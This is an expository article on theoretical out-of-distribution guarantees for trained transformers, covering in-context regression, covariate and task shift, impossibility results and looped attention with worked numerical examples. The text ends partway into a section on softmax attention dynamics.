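# Out-of-distribution guarantees for trained transformers: from named data distributions to any distribution

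## What a guarantee for unseen data has to specify

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost every current language model, turns one sequence of vectors into another of the same length. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) guarantee is a theorem that bounds the trained network's error on test data drawn from a different probability distribution than the training examples.

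Most of statistical learning theory assumes that the training and test distributions are the same. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) notes that this assumption often fails in deployment, as when a medical model moves to another hospital or a vision system gets a new camera. Many theorems that drop the assumption still require a named training distribution, usually Gaussian, so that the averages in the proof have exact formulas. A distribution-independent guarantee holds for every distribution in a stated class. Both kinds of theorem can be summarised as "the trained transformer generalises out of distribution", so it helps to know which parts of the statement to check.

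### Attention with and without the softmax

A transformer works on tokens, and each token is a vector. Put the tokens $e_1, \dots, e_n$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $E$. An attention layer updates every token by adding to it a weighted mixture of all the tokens. To update token $j$, the layer multiplies the tokens by learned matrices to obtain a "query" vector $W^Q e_j$ for token $j$, and a "key" $W^K e_i$ and a "value" $W^V e_i$ for every token $i$. It then takes the inner product of the query with each key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

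$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((W^K e_i)^\top (W^Q e_j)/\rho\big)}{\sum_s \exp\big((W^K e_s)^\top (W^Q e_j)/\rho\big)}, \qquad e_j \leftarrow e_j + W^P \sum_i a_{ij}\, W^V e_i .$$

Here $W^P$ is one more learned matrix and $\rho$ a fixed scaling constant. For all tokens at once, in the notation of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, the layer is

$$f_{\mathrm{Attn}}(E) = E + W^P W^V E \cdot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W^K E)^\top W^Q E}{\rho}\right).$$

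Linear attention is the same layer without the softmax. The matrices then merge in pairs, and what remains is

$$f_{\mathrm{LSA}}(E) = E + W^{PV} E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{\rho}.$$

Every entry of this output is a polynomial of degree at most three in the entries of $E$, which is why so many proofs use linear attention. Theorists disagree somewhat about how much this simplification loses. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, cite earlier evidence that linear attention is informative about nonlinear attention. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, were more cautious and expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of what transformers do.

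In a stack of layers, the output of each layer is the input to the next. With $L$ layers of linear attention, the result is still a polynomial, of degree up to $3^L$. A looped transformer is a stack in which every layer has the same weights. Full transformers also apply a nonlinear step after the attention. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) analyses a version in which a layer with input $X$ and attention output $Z$ returns $\sigma(WZ + UX)$, where $W$ and $U$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately.

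### Regression inside a prompt

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the prompt, with the weights left as they are. The standard toy version is linear regression. A prompt consists of $N$ labelled pairs and one unlabelled input, the query (a different thing from the query vectors inside attention). The labels follow $y_i = \langle w, x_i\rangle$ for a hidden vector $w$, and each prompt has its own $w$, which is the task. Zhang and colleagues arrange the prompt as a matrix,

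$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_{\mathrm{query}} \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and read the predicted label $\hat y$ off the bottom-right corner of the output, where the input had a zero.

A small calculation shows how one layer can do this. Set every entry of $W^{PV}$ to zero except the bottom-right one, which is 1, and let $W^{KQ}$ contain a matrix $A$ in its upper-left block and zeros elsewhere. With $\rho = N$ the prediction becomes

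$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\, x_i^\top A\, x_{\mathrm{query}} .$$

With one-dimensional inputs, the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, the query 3 and $A = 1$, the average of $y_i x_i$ is 2, so the layer outputs 6, which is correct for $w = 2$. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a linear attention layer with hand-constructed weights can reproduce one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples. The formula here is that step when it starts from zero and $A$ is a multiple of the identity. A guarantee about a trained transformer, however, has to show that training reaches suitable weights and that those weights still work when the prompts change.

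Zhang and colleagues define three kinds of shift in prompts. In a task shift, the distribution of labelling functions differs between training and test. In a query shift, the query comes from a different distribution than the other inputs in its prompt. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs $x_i$ differs between training and test. Elsewhere in machine learning, covariate shift means any change in the inputs that leaves the rule from input to label unchanged. A transformer's input is the whole prompt. If the labels are noiseless and the examples determine $w$, the correct answer is a fixed function of the prompt, so even a task shift is a covariate shift in this broader sense.

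### Population loss and empirical loss

For one prompt, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true label. Its average over the whole training distribution $P$ is the population loss, and its average over the $B$ prompts in an actual training set is the empirical loss:

$$L_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\hat y_\theta - y)^2\big], \qquad \hat L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{\tau=1}^{B} \big(\hat y_{\theta,\tau} - y_\tau\big)^2 ,$$

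where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Zhang and colleagues obtain the population loss as the limit of the empirical loss when $B$ goes to infinity (with a factor of one half that changes nothing). The number $N$ of examples inside each prompt stays finite in that limit. This is easy to overlook: "infinite training data" in this literature usually means infinitely many prompts, not infinitely long ones. The number of examples in a test prompt is a separate quantity again, usually $M$.

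For trained weights $\hat\theta$ and a test distribution $Q$, the loss on the test distribution splits exactly into

$$L_Q(\hat\theta) = \hat L_B(\hat\theta) + \big[L_P(\hat\theta) - \hat L_B(\hat\theta)\big] + \big[L_Q(\hat\theta) - L_P(\hat\theta)\big].$$

Anyone who trains the model can measure $\hat L_B$. The difference $L_P - \hat L_B$ comes from having only $B$ prompts, and a finite-sample guarantee bounds it in terms of $B$. Changing the distribution from $P$ to $Q$ changes the loss by $L_Q - L_P$, which more prompts from $P$ do not in general reduce.

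A proof that starts from the population loss assumes that training on a finite sample adds no error. Experiments can approximate this condition by using fresh data throughout training. In their main experiments, von Oswald and colleagues generated a new batch of tasks at every optimisation step, so no task was repeated. They analysed a fixed dataset separately in an appendix. Good results with fresh prompts at every step are weak evidence about a model trained repeatedly on one fixed dataset.

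### The parts of a guarantee

An out-of-distribution theorem has to specify five things, and changing any of them changes the theorem: the training distribution $P$, the set of test distributions, the rule that produces the labels, the training procedure and the measure of error.

The training procedure is perhaps the part that readers most often skip. Gatmiry and colleagues study global minimisers of the population loss, that is, weights with the lowest possible loss, however one might find them. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, start from a minimiser of the empirical loss over a finite number of prompts. Zhang and colleagues follow gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

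$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L_P(\theta),$$

from starting weights of a prescribed form. Practitioners run none of these. They take a finite number of noisy steps on a finite dataset, and a theorem about gradient descent on a finite set is correspondingly harder to prove and closer to practice.

A guarantee also has to specify whether it covers every global minimiser or only some. Several weight settings can reach the same lowest training loss but compute different functions away from the training data, and a claim about all of them is false if even one doesn't satisfy it.

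A guarantee also has to specify how error is measured, because an average can hide large errors on rare inputs. Suppose a network has error 0 on 99% of its training distribution and error 100 on the remaining 1%. Its average error is 1. A test distribution that puts half its probability on the bad 1% raises the average to 50, even though it contains only kinds of input found in the training distribution. A worst-case measure would have given 100 on the training distribution.

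If a class of test distributions is rich enough, a bound on the average loss under every distribution in it is also a worst-case bound. Gatmiry and colleagues consider all distributions over covariance matrices whose eigenvalues lie between two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. (The covariance matrix of a prompt describes how widely its inputs spread in each direction.) This class includes the distributions that put all their probability on one matrix, so a small average loss under every distribution in the class means a small loss at every matrix in the range.

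When labels are noisy, even a perfect predictor has some error. Ma and colleagues therefore bound the excess risk, which is the model's error minus the error of a predictor given the distribution behind each prompt.

With $\hat\theta(P)$ for the weights that training on $P$ produces, guarantees come in three forms.

| Form | Statement | Example of the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| One to one | $L_Q(\hat\theta(P)) \le \varepsilon$ for one named $P$ and one named $Q$ | Zhang and colleagues: Gaussian inputs and Gaussian task vectors, in training and in test |
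| One to many | $L_Q(\hat\theta(P)) \le \varepsilon$ for one $P$ and every $Q$ in a class $\mathcal{Q}$ | Ma and colleagues: one pretraining law, and every test law within a fixed chi-squared divergence of it |
| Many to many | $L_Q(\hat\theta(P)) \le \varepsilon(P,Q)$ for every $P$ in a class $\mathcal{P}$ and every $Q$ in a class $\mathcal{Q}(P)$ | Gatmiry and colleagues: training and test laws on covariance matrices with eigenvalues between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, under further conditions |

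These categories are not perfectly distinct. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows Gaussian inputs with any positive definite covariance matrix, so it covers a family of training distributions, all of them Gaussian. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues go further and write their training problem as an expectation over an input whose distribution they do not name.

In every row the weights depend on $P$ alone. If they could also depend on $Q$, the claim would be far weaker, because anyone could satisfy it by training again on $Q$.

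A guarantee can also cover many training laws $P$ without covering many test laws $Q$ for each one, or the reverse. Classical learning theory has bounds that hold for every training law, but only for the test law $Q = P$. In the table's terms, that is many to many with the smallest possible $\mathcal{Q}(P)$. These bounds are distribution-independent but give no guarantee out of distribution, whereas a theorem about one Gaussian training law can cover a wide class of test laws. A stronger requirement is that in-context learning itself work whatever law the inputs in the prompt come from.

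### Two rules that no training set can tell apart

A small example shows why no theorem can let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every distribution without giving something up elsewhere.

Let the training inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, and consider the labelling rules $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 1 - |x - 1|$. Between 0 and 1 they give identical labels. Beyond 1, $f$ keeps rising while $g$ turns back down, and at $x = 3$ the labels are 3 and $-1$. A learner with a million training examples has the same million examples under either rule. Whatever number $p$ it predicts at $x = 3$, the average of its squared errors under the two rules is

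$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p-3)^2 + (p+1)^2\big] = (p-1)^2 + 4 ,$$

so under at least one of them the squared error is 4 or more. Another billion examples would not lower that figure. If the test law puts a tenth of its probability on $x = 3$, the expected squared error is at least 0.4 under one of the two rules.

Zhao proves the general version for classification. Let $A$ be a region with probability zero under the training law and positive probability $Q(A)$ under the test law, and let two rules agree outside $A$ but assign opposite labels inside it. Both rules produce the same training data, so the learner outputs the same predictor for both, and it must be wrong somewhere in $A$ under at least one. With two possible labels, the predictor's error rates on $A$ under the two rules add up to $Q(A)$, so one of them is at least $Q(A)/2$.

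The same obstacle appears in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) observe that if the states the expert visits in the test environment are entirely different from those in training, even infinite labelled training data cannot determine what the expert would do there.

A guarantee therefore has to limit the test laws, the rules or the learner. In the numerical example, it is enough to confine the test laws to the interval from 0 to 1, or to restrict the rules to linear functions, which removes $g$. A weaker restriction, which gives a weaker guarantee, is to require the rules to have Lipschitz constant 1, so that their output never changes by more than the input does. Both $f$ and $g$ satisfy this. Two such rules that agree up to $x = 1$ can differ by at most $2t$ at a distance $t$ beyond it. At $x = 3$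 that allows a gap of 4, which is exactly the gap between $f$ and $g$. The Lipschitz condition can therefore support an error bound that grows with the distance from the training data, but not a constant one.

Limiting the functions a learner can output helps when the possible rules are limited in the same way, but it can fail otherwise. For example, a learner that can output only linear functions will return $f$ in both cases, and if the true rule is $g$, it will be off by 4 at $x = 3$. The other option is to require less of the learner, as Goel and colleagues do by allowing it to stop.

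*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examined which assumptions let a learner succeed when it has labelled training data and unlabelled test data. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), which reviews such results, it is not enough to assume the weaker condition that the rule stays the same between training and test and that some available predictor is accurate on both. The learner's error can still exceed one half with probability above one half unless the two input distributions are also close. The rules $f$ and $g$ show how this can happen. Whichever rule is true applies in both training and test, and a perfect predictor exists, but the learner cannot tell from the labelled data which rule is true.

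In-context linear regression has the same ambiguity, even though its labels are always linear and a long enough prompt determines $w$. The training data don't determine which function from prompts to answers the model learns. Suppose that all training inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, as in the main experiments of von Oswald and colleagues. One function fits a linear rule to the examples in any prompt. A second function does the same when all the inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, and returns 0 otherwise. Their training losses are identical, so a proof that training produces the first function and not the second must rely on the architecture or the path that training takes.

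Linear attention provides part of such a guarantee. Linear-attention networks compute polynomials, and polynomials that agree on a region of positive volume agree everywhere. Two of these networks that match exactly on such a region of prompts therefore match on all prompts of that length. If they match only approximately, they can still differ greatly outside the region. One layer of linear attention can compute polynomials of degree at most 3, and two layers can reach degree 9. A polynomial of degree 3 in one variable that stays within 0.01 of zero between $-1$ and $1$ can reach 0.26 at the point 2, and one of degree 9 can reach about 702. Whether a trained network comes close to these extremes depends on its weights.

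A Gaussian training law gives some probability to every region of positive volume, which rules out the region $A$ in the impossibility proof for any test law with a density. This helps with the population loss, but not necessarily with the loss on a finite training set. A standard Gaussian variable lies more than 6 from zero about twice in a billion draws, so two rules that differ only in that range will agree on an entire training set of a million independent draws with a probability of about 99.8%.

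The size of the class of test laws is then a modelling decision. Zhao defines OOD risk as the highest risk over a set of test environments, and points out that no learner can succeed if the set is so large that it includes arbitrary labels, but that too small a set may omit the shift that occurs in deployment. Gatmiry and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect good behaviour under all possible distributions, and restrict their class to linear labels and a bounded range of eigenvalues. Ma and colleagues instead limit the density ratio between test and training laws. Chi-squared divergence is infinite whenever the test law gives probability to a region that the training law misses, so their class excludes every test law that the impossibility proof could use.

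## Proofs that assume Gaussian training data, and how far they extend

The best-known analysis of a trained transformer, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, assumes Gaussian training data and derives an exact formula for the learned predictor. Anyone can use that formula to calculate how the predictor behaves on a different test distribution. Much of the later theory of in-context learning builds on this analysis.

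The model is one layer of linear attention, trained on noiseless linear regression prompts. Each training prompt has a task vector $w$ drawn from $N(0, I_d)$. The inputs and the query are drawn from $N(0, \Lambda)$, with the same covariance matrix $\Lambda$ in every prompt. Gradient flow minimises the population loss.

### Where the Gaussian enters the formula

The starting weights have a number $u$ in the bottom-right corner of $W^{PV}$, a matrix $U$ in the upper-left block of $W^{KQ}$, and zeros elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow leaves those zeros at zero. Write $\hat\Lambda = \frac1N\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ for the empirical covariance of the inputs in a prompt, and $C = uU$. Since $y_i = \langle w, x_i\rangle$, the prediction is $\hat y = w^\top \hat\Lambda C x_{\mathrm{query}}$, and its average squared error is

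$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - w^\top x_{\mathrm{query}})^2\big] = \mathrm{tr}\big(C^\top\, \mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2]\, C \Lambda\big) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda C \Lambda) + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda).$$

Averaging over $w$ requires only that $w$ has mean zero and identity covariance. Averaging over the query requires only its covariance. Neither step needs a Gaussian. The term $\mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2]$ needs more information, because it contains fourth moments of the inputs:

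$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2] = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\Lambda^2 + \frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|x\|^2 x x^\top\big].$$

For a Gaussian, the last expectation equals $2\Lambda^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\Lambda$. The sum then simplifies to $\Gamma\Lambda$, where

$$\Gamma = \Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I_d ,$$

and the loss is lowest at $C = \Gamma^{-1}$.

Training could fail to reach the minimum, because gradient flow changes $u$ and $U$ separately and the loss is not convex in these variables. If both are zero, for example, the gradient vanishes although the loss is well above its minimum. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds along the training path, which means that the squared length of the gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and its minimum. Training therefore can't stall before it reaches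 the minimum. The proof requires starting weights that are nonzero but small, with a scale $\sigma$ that satisfies $\sigma^2\|\Gamma\|\sqrt d < 2$.

On a test prompt with $M$ examples, the trained layer predicts

$$\hat y = x_{\mathrm{query}}^\top\, \Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i\Big).$$

If the inputs had another distribution with covariance $\Lambda$ and finite fourth moments, the same calculation would give the minimiser $C = \mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2]^{-1}\Lambda$, which also tends to $\Lambda^{-1}$ as the training prompts get longer. The Gaussian shape therefore affects the minimiser only through terms of order $1/N$, though this does not extend the convergence proof to other distributions. The minimiser depends on $\Lambda$ however long the prompts are, and this dependence makes the layer fragile.

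### Training on variance 1 and testing on variance 4

In one dimension, with training variance 1, $\Gamma$ is the number $1 + 2/N$. The layer predicts with the slope

$$\hat w = \frac{\frac1M\sum_i x_i^2}{1+2/N}\; w .$$

In a long test prompt, the average of $x_i^2$ is close to the variance of the test inputs. With $N = 100$, the layer's slope is 0.98 times the true slope when the test inputs have variance 1, and 3.92 times the true slope when they have variance 4. If $w = 2$ and the query is 3, the correct answer is 6, but the layer returns about 5.9 when the variance is 1 and about 23.5 when it is 4.

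Adding examples to the prompt doesn't help, because the average of $x_i^2$ just converges to 4. The layer divides by a number fixed during training, whereas ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, divides by the sum of $x_i^2$ in the current prompt and is exactly right in both cases.

For long prompts and test variance $v$, the layer's expected squared error is $(v-1)^2$ times that of a predictor that always answers 0. The layer is worse than that predictor when the test variance exceeds 2, and at variance 4 its error is nine times as large.

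Some error remains even without a shift. In one dimension the expected squared error, relative to that of always answering 0, is $(2/M + 4/N^2)/\Gamma^2$. For $d$ dimensions and a covariance matrix with condition number $\kappa$ (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue), Zhang and colleagues bound the expected squared error by

$$\frac{(d+1)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{M} + \frac{(1+2d+d^2\kappa)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N^2}.$$

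Longer test prompts reduce only the first term. The second reflects the length of the training prompts, and nothing at test time removes it.

### Shifts that do no harm, and one that does

Changing the task does no harm as long as the inputs keep their covariance. Zhang and colleagues prove this for test prompts whose inputs still follow $N(0,\Lambda)$ but whose labels can have almost any relation to the inputs, provided certain moments are finite. The layer's error is then at most that of the best linear predictor for the test data, plus terms of order $1/M$ and $1/N^2$. The result covers noisy labels, nonlinear labels and task vectors $w$ of any length. However, the extra terms grow with the square of that length, and the best linear predictor may be poor when the labels are nonlinear.

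A change in the query's distribution is also harmless if the labels are linear and the prompt is long, because the layer then multiplies the query by a vector close to $w$. This can fail when the prompt is short. For example, if $\Lambda$ is the identity and the query is orthogonal to every input in the prompt, the layer outputs 0 whatever the true label is.

The layer fails under a covariate shift because multiplying all test inputs by $c$ multiplies the predicted slope by $c^2$, as in the example with $c = 2$. Zhang and colleagues note that Garg and colleagues (2022) had observed the same failure in experiments with trained transformers.

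Varying the covariance during training does not fix the problem in this setting. Zhang and colleagues analysed the case where each prompt has a new random diagonal covariance matrix $\Lambda$. Gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, but the layer at that minimum fails even on new prompts from the same random process. In one dimension with long prompts, the layer does best by multiplying by the constant $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]/\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]$, where $\lambda$ is the random variance. If $\lambda$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, this constant is $2/6 = 1/3$. A prompt with variance $\lambda$ then gets the slope $\lambda w/3$ instead of $w$, which is correct only when $\lambda = 3$ and too shallow for the roughly 95% of prompts with smaller variance.

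More varied data can't fix this limit of the architecture, because the correct multiplier is $1/\lambda$ and one constant cannot equal $1/\lambda$ for every $\lambda$. A larger GPT-2-type network performed better in the same paper's tests, though not at the largest scalings, and looped transformers can handle a range of covariances.

### From recovered weights to arbitrary test data

Training finds the best possible weights for the linear-attention layer, but the layer still fails on new covariances because those weights encode a rule that is correct for only one covariance. If training finds a rule that is correct for every input, a guarantee proved for a single named training distribution can cover a very wide class of test distributions.

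The simplest case is a linear map. Let the true rule be $x \mapsto W^*x$, let training return $\hat W$, and let $\Delta = \hat W - W^*$. For any test law $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\|\Delta x\|^2 \le \|\Delta\|_F^2\;\mathbb{E}_Q\|x\|^2 ,$$

where $\|\Delta\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta$. The training law doesn't appear on the right-hand side at all. A small error in the weights means a small error on any data whose average squared length is bounded, even if the training law gives that data probability zero.

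The training law matters at an earlier point, where a small loss has to imply a small error in the weights. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}_P[xx^\top]$, the training loss is at least $\lambda_{\min}\|\Delta\|_F^2$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\|\Delta x\|^2 \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q\|x\|^2}{\lambda_{\min}}\;\mathbb{E}_P\|\Delta x\|^2 .$$

A standard Gaussian has $\lambda_{\min} = 1$. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing, which is correct because the data contain no information about $W^*$ in that direction. The argument requires only that the training data vary in every direction, and a standard Gaussian is the most convenient distribution with that property.

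### A transformer that recovers its teacher

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, carry out this argument for a one-layer transformer with softmax attention. The labels come from a "teacher", a fixed function that the transformer has to imitate:

$$f^*(X) = \sigma(V^* X S^*).$$

The columns of $X$ are $D$ tokens. For each output position, $S^*$ averages $K$ of the tokens. $V^*$ is a linear map with $p$ outputs, and $\sigma$ is the identity, ReLU, or leaky ReLU. Teachers of this form include a convolution layer with average pooling, a graph convolution on a regular graph, and a rule that averages a fixed set of tokens.

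The result relies heavily on the transformer's simplified attention, in which the weights depend only on the tokens' positions and not on their contents. Apart from $\sigma$, the trained network is therefore linear in $X$, much like the simple case above.

The training theorem assumes that the tokens are independent standard Gaussian vectors and that gradient descent on the population loss starts from zero. The number of tokens $D$ must be at least a certain polynomial in $p$ and $K$, and the step size $\eta$ at most of order $p^{-1}D^{-5/2}$. After $T$ steps, both the attention weights and the value matrix are within a distance of order $1/\sqrt T$ of the teacher's. The excess training loss is of order $KD^4/(\eta T)$, with a matching lower bound.

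For the out-of-distribution theorem, the test inputs and labels can follow any law under which each column has a second moment of at most $\xi$. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, once the number of steps exceeds

$$T_\varepsilon = O\!\left(\frac{K D^6 \xi^2 \|V^*\|_F^2}{\eta\,\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

the transformer's loss on the test data is at most the teacher's loss plus $\varepsilon$. The cost in training steps is high on paper. With only 20 tokens, $D^6$ is already 64 million.

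The theorem bounds only the transformer's excess loss over the teacher, not its total loss. The test labels can be anything, so if the true rule in the test environment differs from the teacher, the teacher's loss may be very large, and the transformer's will be too. The arbitrary labels also explain why the excess loss falls more slowly than in training. When the teacher's predictions are wrong, a small difference between transformer and teacher can add to the teacher's error, and the added loss is proportional to the difference rather than to its square. In simulations with exponentially distributed test inputs, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that the excess loss fell roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, in line with the bound.

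### Repeating a learned step

Attention that depends only on position can't adapt to the examples in a prompt, so in-context learning needs a different correct rule, a learning algorithm that works on any dataset. Zhang and Cao (2026) obtain one for classification in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*. Each prompt has $n$ examples with labels $y_i = \mathrm{sign}\langle\theta^*, x_i\rangle$, and the transformer must output the direction of the hidden vector $\theta^*$.

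Let $z_i = y_i x_i$. The exponential loss of a candidate $\theta$ on the prompt is $\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i e^{-\langle\theta, z_i\rangle}$, and dividing its gradient by the loss gives

$$-\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\mathcal{L}(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e^{-\langle\theta,z_i\rangle}}{\sum_s e^{-\langle\theta,z_s\rangle}}\, z_i .$$

The right-hand side is an average of the $z_i$ with softmax weights, so one softmax attention layer can compute it exactly. Adding a multiple of this average to $\theta$ is a step of normalised gradient descent.

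Zhang and Cao train a single layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, which does not divide by the loss. The inputs follow $N(0,\sigma^2 I)$ and $n$ is at least of order $d^2$. They prove that training reduces to two numbers, $C_1$ and $C_2$, which converge to within order $1/d$ of $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and 1, where $\alpha$ is the step size being imitated. The trained layer therefore performs normalised gradient descent, although its training targets came from ordinary gradient descent. Small errors in the two numbers do not matter, because any positive values give normalised gradient descent with step size $C_1/C_2$ on inputs multiplied by $C_2$, and multiplying all the inputs by a positive number changes neither the labels nor the correct direction.

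Applying the trained layer $L$ times gives a looped transformer. The test inputs may follow any law with mean zero, a positive definite covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a log-concave density, which means that the logarithm of the density is a concave function. Gaussian and Laplace distributions are examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the output $\theta_L$ satisfies

$$\left\|\frac{\theta_L}{\|\theta_L\|} - \theta^*\right\| \le O\!\left(\frac{\log n}{\alpha L} + \frac{d\log\rho}{n}\right), \qquad \rho = \max\{n,\, d,\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)^{-1},\, \delta^{-1}\}.$$

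The $1/L$ term bounds the distance from $\theta_L$ to the maximum-margin direction, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap. This bound comes from an earlier theorem about normalised gradient descent and holds for any linearly separable data. Log-concavity is needed only for the other term, the distance between the maximum-margin direction and $\theta^*$. The test covariance appears in the bound only inside a logarithm, so changing the variance from 1 to 4, which ruins the one-layer regression model, barely affects the bound.

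In tests with 500 examples per prompt and 20 or 30 dimensions, the looped model stayed close to true normalised gradient descent on Gaussian, Laplace and uniform inputs. The uniform inputs used numbers between 0 and 1, whose mean isn't zero, so that result falls slightly outside the theorem. The main gap between theorem and practice is that Zhang and Cao prove that training works for one layer, then repeat that layer by hand. They also trained loops of 5, 10 and 20 layers from scratch and found similar weights in the 20-layer model, but have no proof for this case.

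The same idea works for regression. Huang and colleagues (2025), from whom Zhang and Cao take the task of predicting the weight vector, posed it for linear labels. A gradient step with step size $\eta$ changes an estimate $w_l$ to $w_l + \eta\hat\Lambda(w - w_l)$, so after $L$ steps the remaining error is

$$w - w_L = (I - \eta\hat\Lambda)^L (w - w_0).$$

With repeated steps, the error shrinks to zero for every covariance whose eigenvalues lie strictly between 0 and $2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.4$, each step multiplies the error by 0.6 for inputs of variance 1 and by $-0.6$ for inputs of variance 4, so about 0.6% of the error remains after ten steps in both cases. At variance 6, each step multiplies the error by $-1.4$, and after ten steps it is 29 times its starting size. Repetition therefore widens the range of covariances the model can handle, but only to those with eigenvalues below $2/\eta$,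 which is 5 in this example.

A model can repeat the step with a loop or with chain of thought, in which it writes each estimate into its prompt and reads it back before computing the next. If each written step is an exact gradient step, the condition on the covariance is the same as for the loop.

One-nearest-neighbour prediction, which returns the label of the example closest to the query, is another rule defined without a distribution. Zhang and Cao cite a proof by Li and colleagues (2024) that training can produce this rule. Softmax attention approximates it if the score of example $i$ is $-\beta\|x_i - x_{\mathrm{query}}\|^2$ with $\beta$ large. If the nearest example is closer than all others by at least $g$ in squared distance, the other $N-1$ examples have a total attention weight of at most $(N-1)e^{-\beta g}$. With 100 examples, $\beta = 200$ and $g = 0.1$, this bound is about two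 parts in ten million. With $g = 0.01$, it exceeds 1, so it is useless.

The condition on $g$ depends only on the prompt, so anyone can check it without knowing which distribution the prompt came from. However, matching the rule does not guarantee a correct prediction, since the nearest example may have a different label from the query.

### Tasks between two subspaces

A guarantee based on weight recovery covers only the directions in which the training data and tasks vary. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies one layer of linear attention with inputs drawn from $N(0, I_d)$ in both training and test, so only the tasks change. It compares two training distributions for the task vector $w$. In the first, $w$ lies almost entirely in a single $r$-dimensional subspace. In the second, $w$ lies in that subspace half the time and in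 a second, orthogonal subspace the other half. The test tasks come from a subspace at an angle $\theta$ between the two.

With both subspaces in training, the model generalises to every angle. Kwon and colleagues prove that for label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and $r$, the test error is below $\sigma^2 + \delta$ whenever

$$M \ge N > \big(2(r+\sigma^2)+1\big)\Big(\frac r\delta - 1\Big).$$

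With $r = 5$, no noise and $\delta = 0.5$, prompts of 100 examples are enough. In the theorem's limit, test tasks at angles strictly between the two subspaces have probability zero under the training distribution, so this generalisation is strictly out-of-distribution.

The optimal layer multiplies each direction of the task by a factor that depends on $\tau$, the variance of the training tasks in that direction. If $T = \mathbb{E}[ww^\top]$, a calculation like the one for $\Gamma$ gives the factor as

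$$a(\tau) = \frac{\tau}{(1+\frac1N)\,\tau + \frac{1}{N}\big(\mathrm{tr}(T)+\sigma^2\big)} .$$

With two subspaces, $\tau$ is $1/2$ in all $2r$ directions and the factor is close to 1 for long prompts, so any combination of the training directions passes through the layer nearly unchanged. With one subspace, $\tau$ is close to 0 everywhere outside it, so the layer removes the part of the task that lies outside the subspace. The error then approaches $r\sin^2\theta$ as prompts get longer, and when $\theta$ is a right angle, the model is no better than one that always predicts 0.

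The failing case, which Kwon and colleagues describe as training on a single Gaussian, fails because of the directions its tasks cover, not the shape of their distribution. The population loss of a linear-attention layer depends on the tasks only through $T$, so a single Gaussian spread over all $2r$ directions, with the same $T$ as the mixture, would produce the same optimal weights and succeed equally well.

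How strongly the training data cover a direction also matters, because a direction can have positive probability in training and still be effectively absent. If the variance outside the subspace is 0.001 and $r = 5$, the factor there is about 0.02 for training prompts of 100 examples and about 0.995 for prompts of a million.

The theorem describes the weights with the lowest population loss but doesn't show that training finds them. In an experiment with nonlinear functions, Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on multiples of three cosine functions, with one function per prompt. The model's error was negligible on combinations of all three. When they trained on only one of the functions, the error grew as the test function moved away from it.

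### The error of one softmax layer on new inputs

In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an exact formula for softmax attention under a different kind of shift, in the inputs. They assume that every training input is one of $K$ orthonormal vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$. The tasks are standard Gaussian, but the inputs are not. At test time, the inputs come from another orthonormal set $u_1, \dots, u_K$, and every prompt contains each vector equally often.

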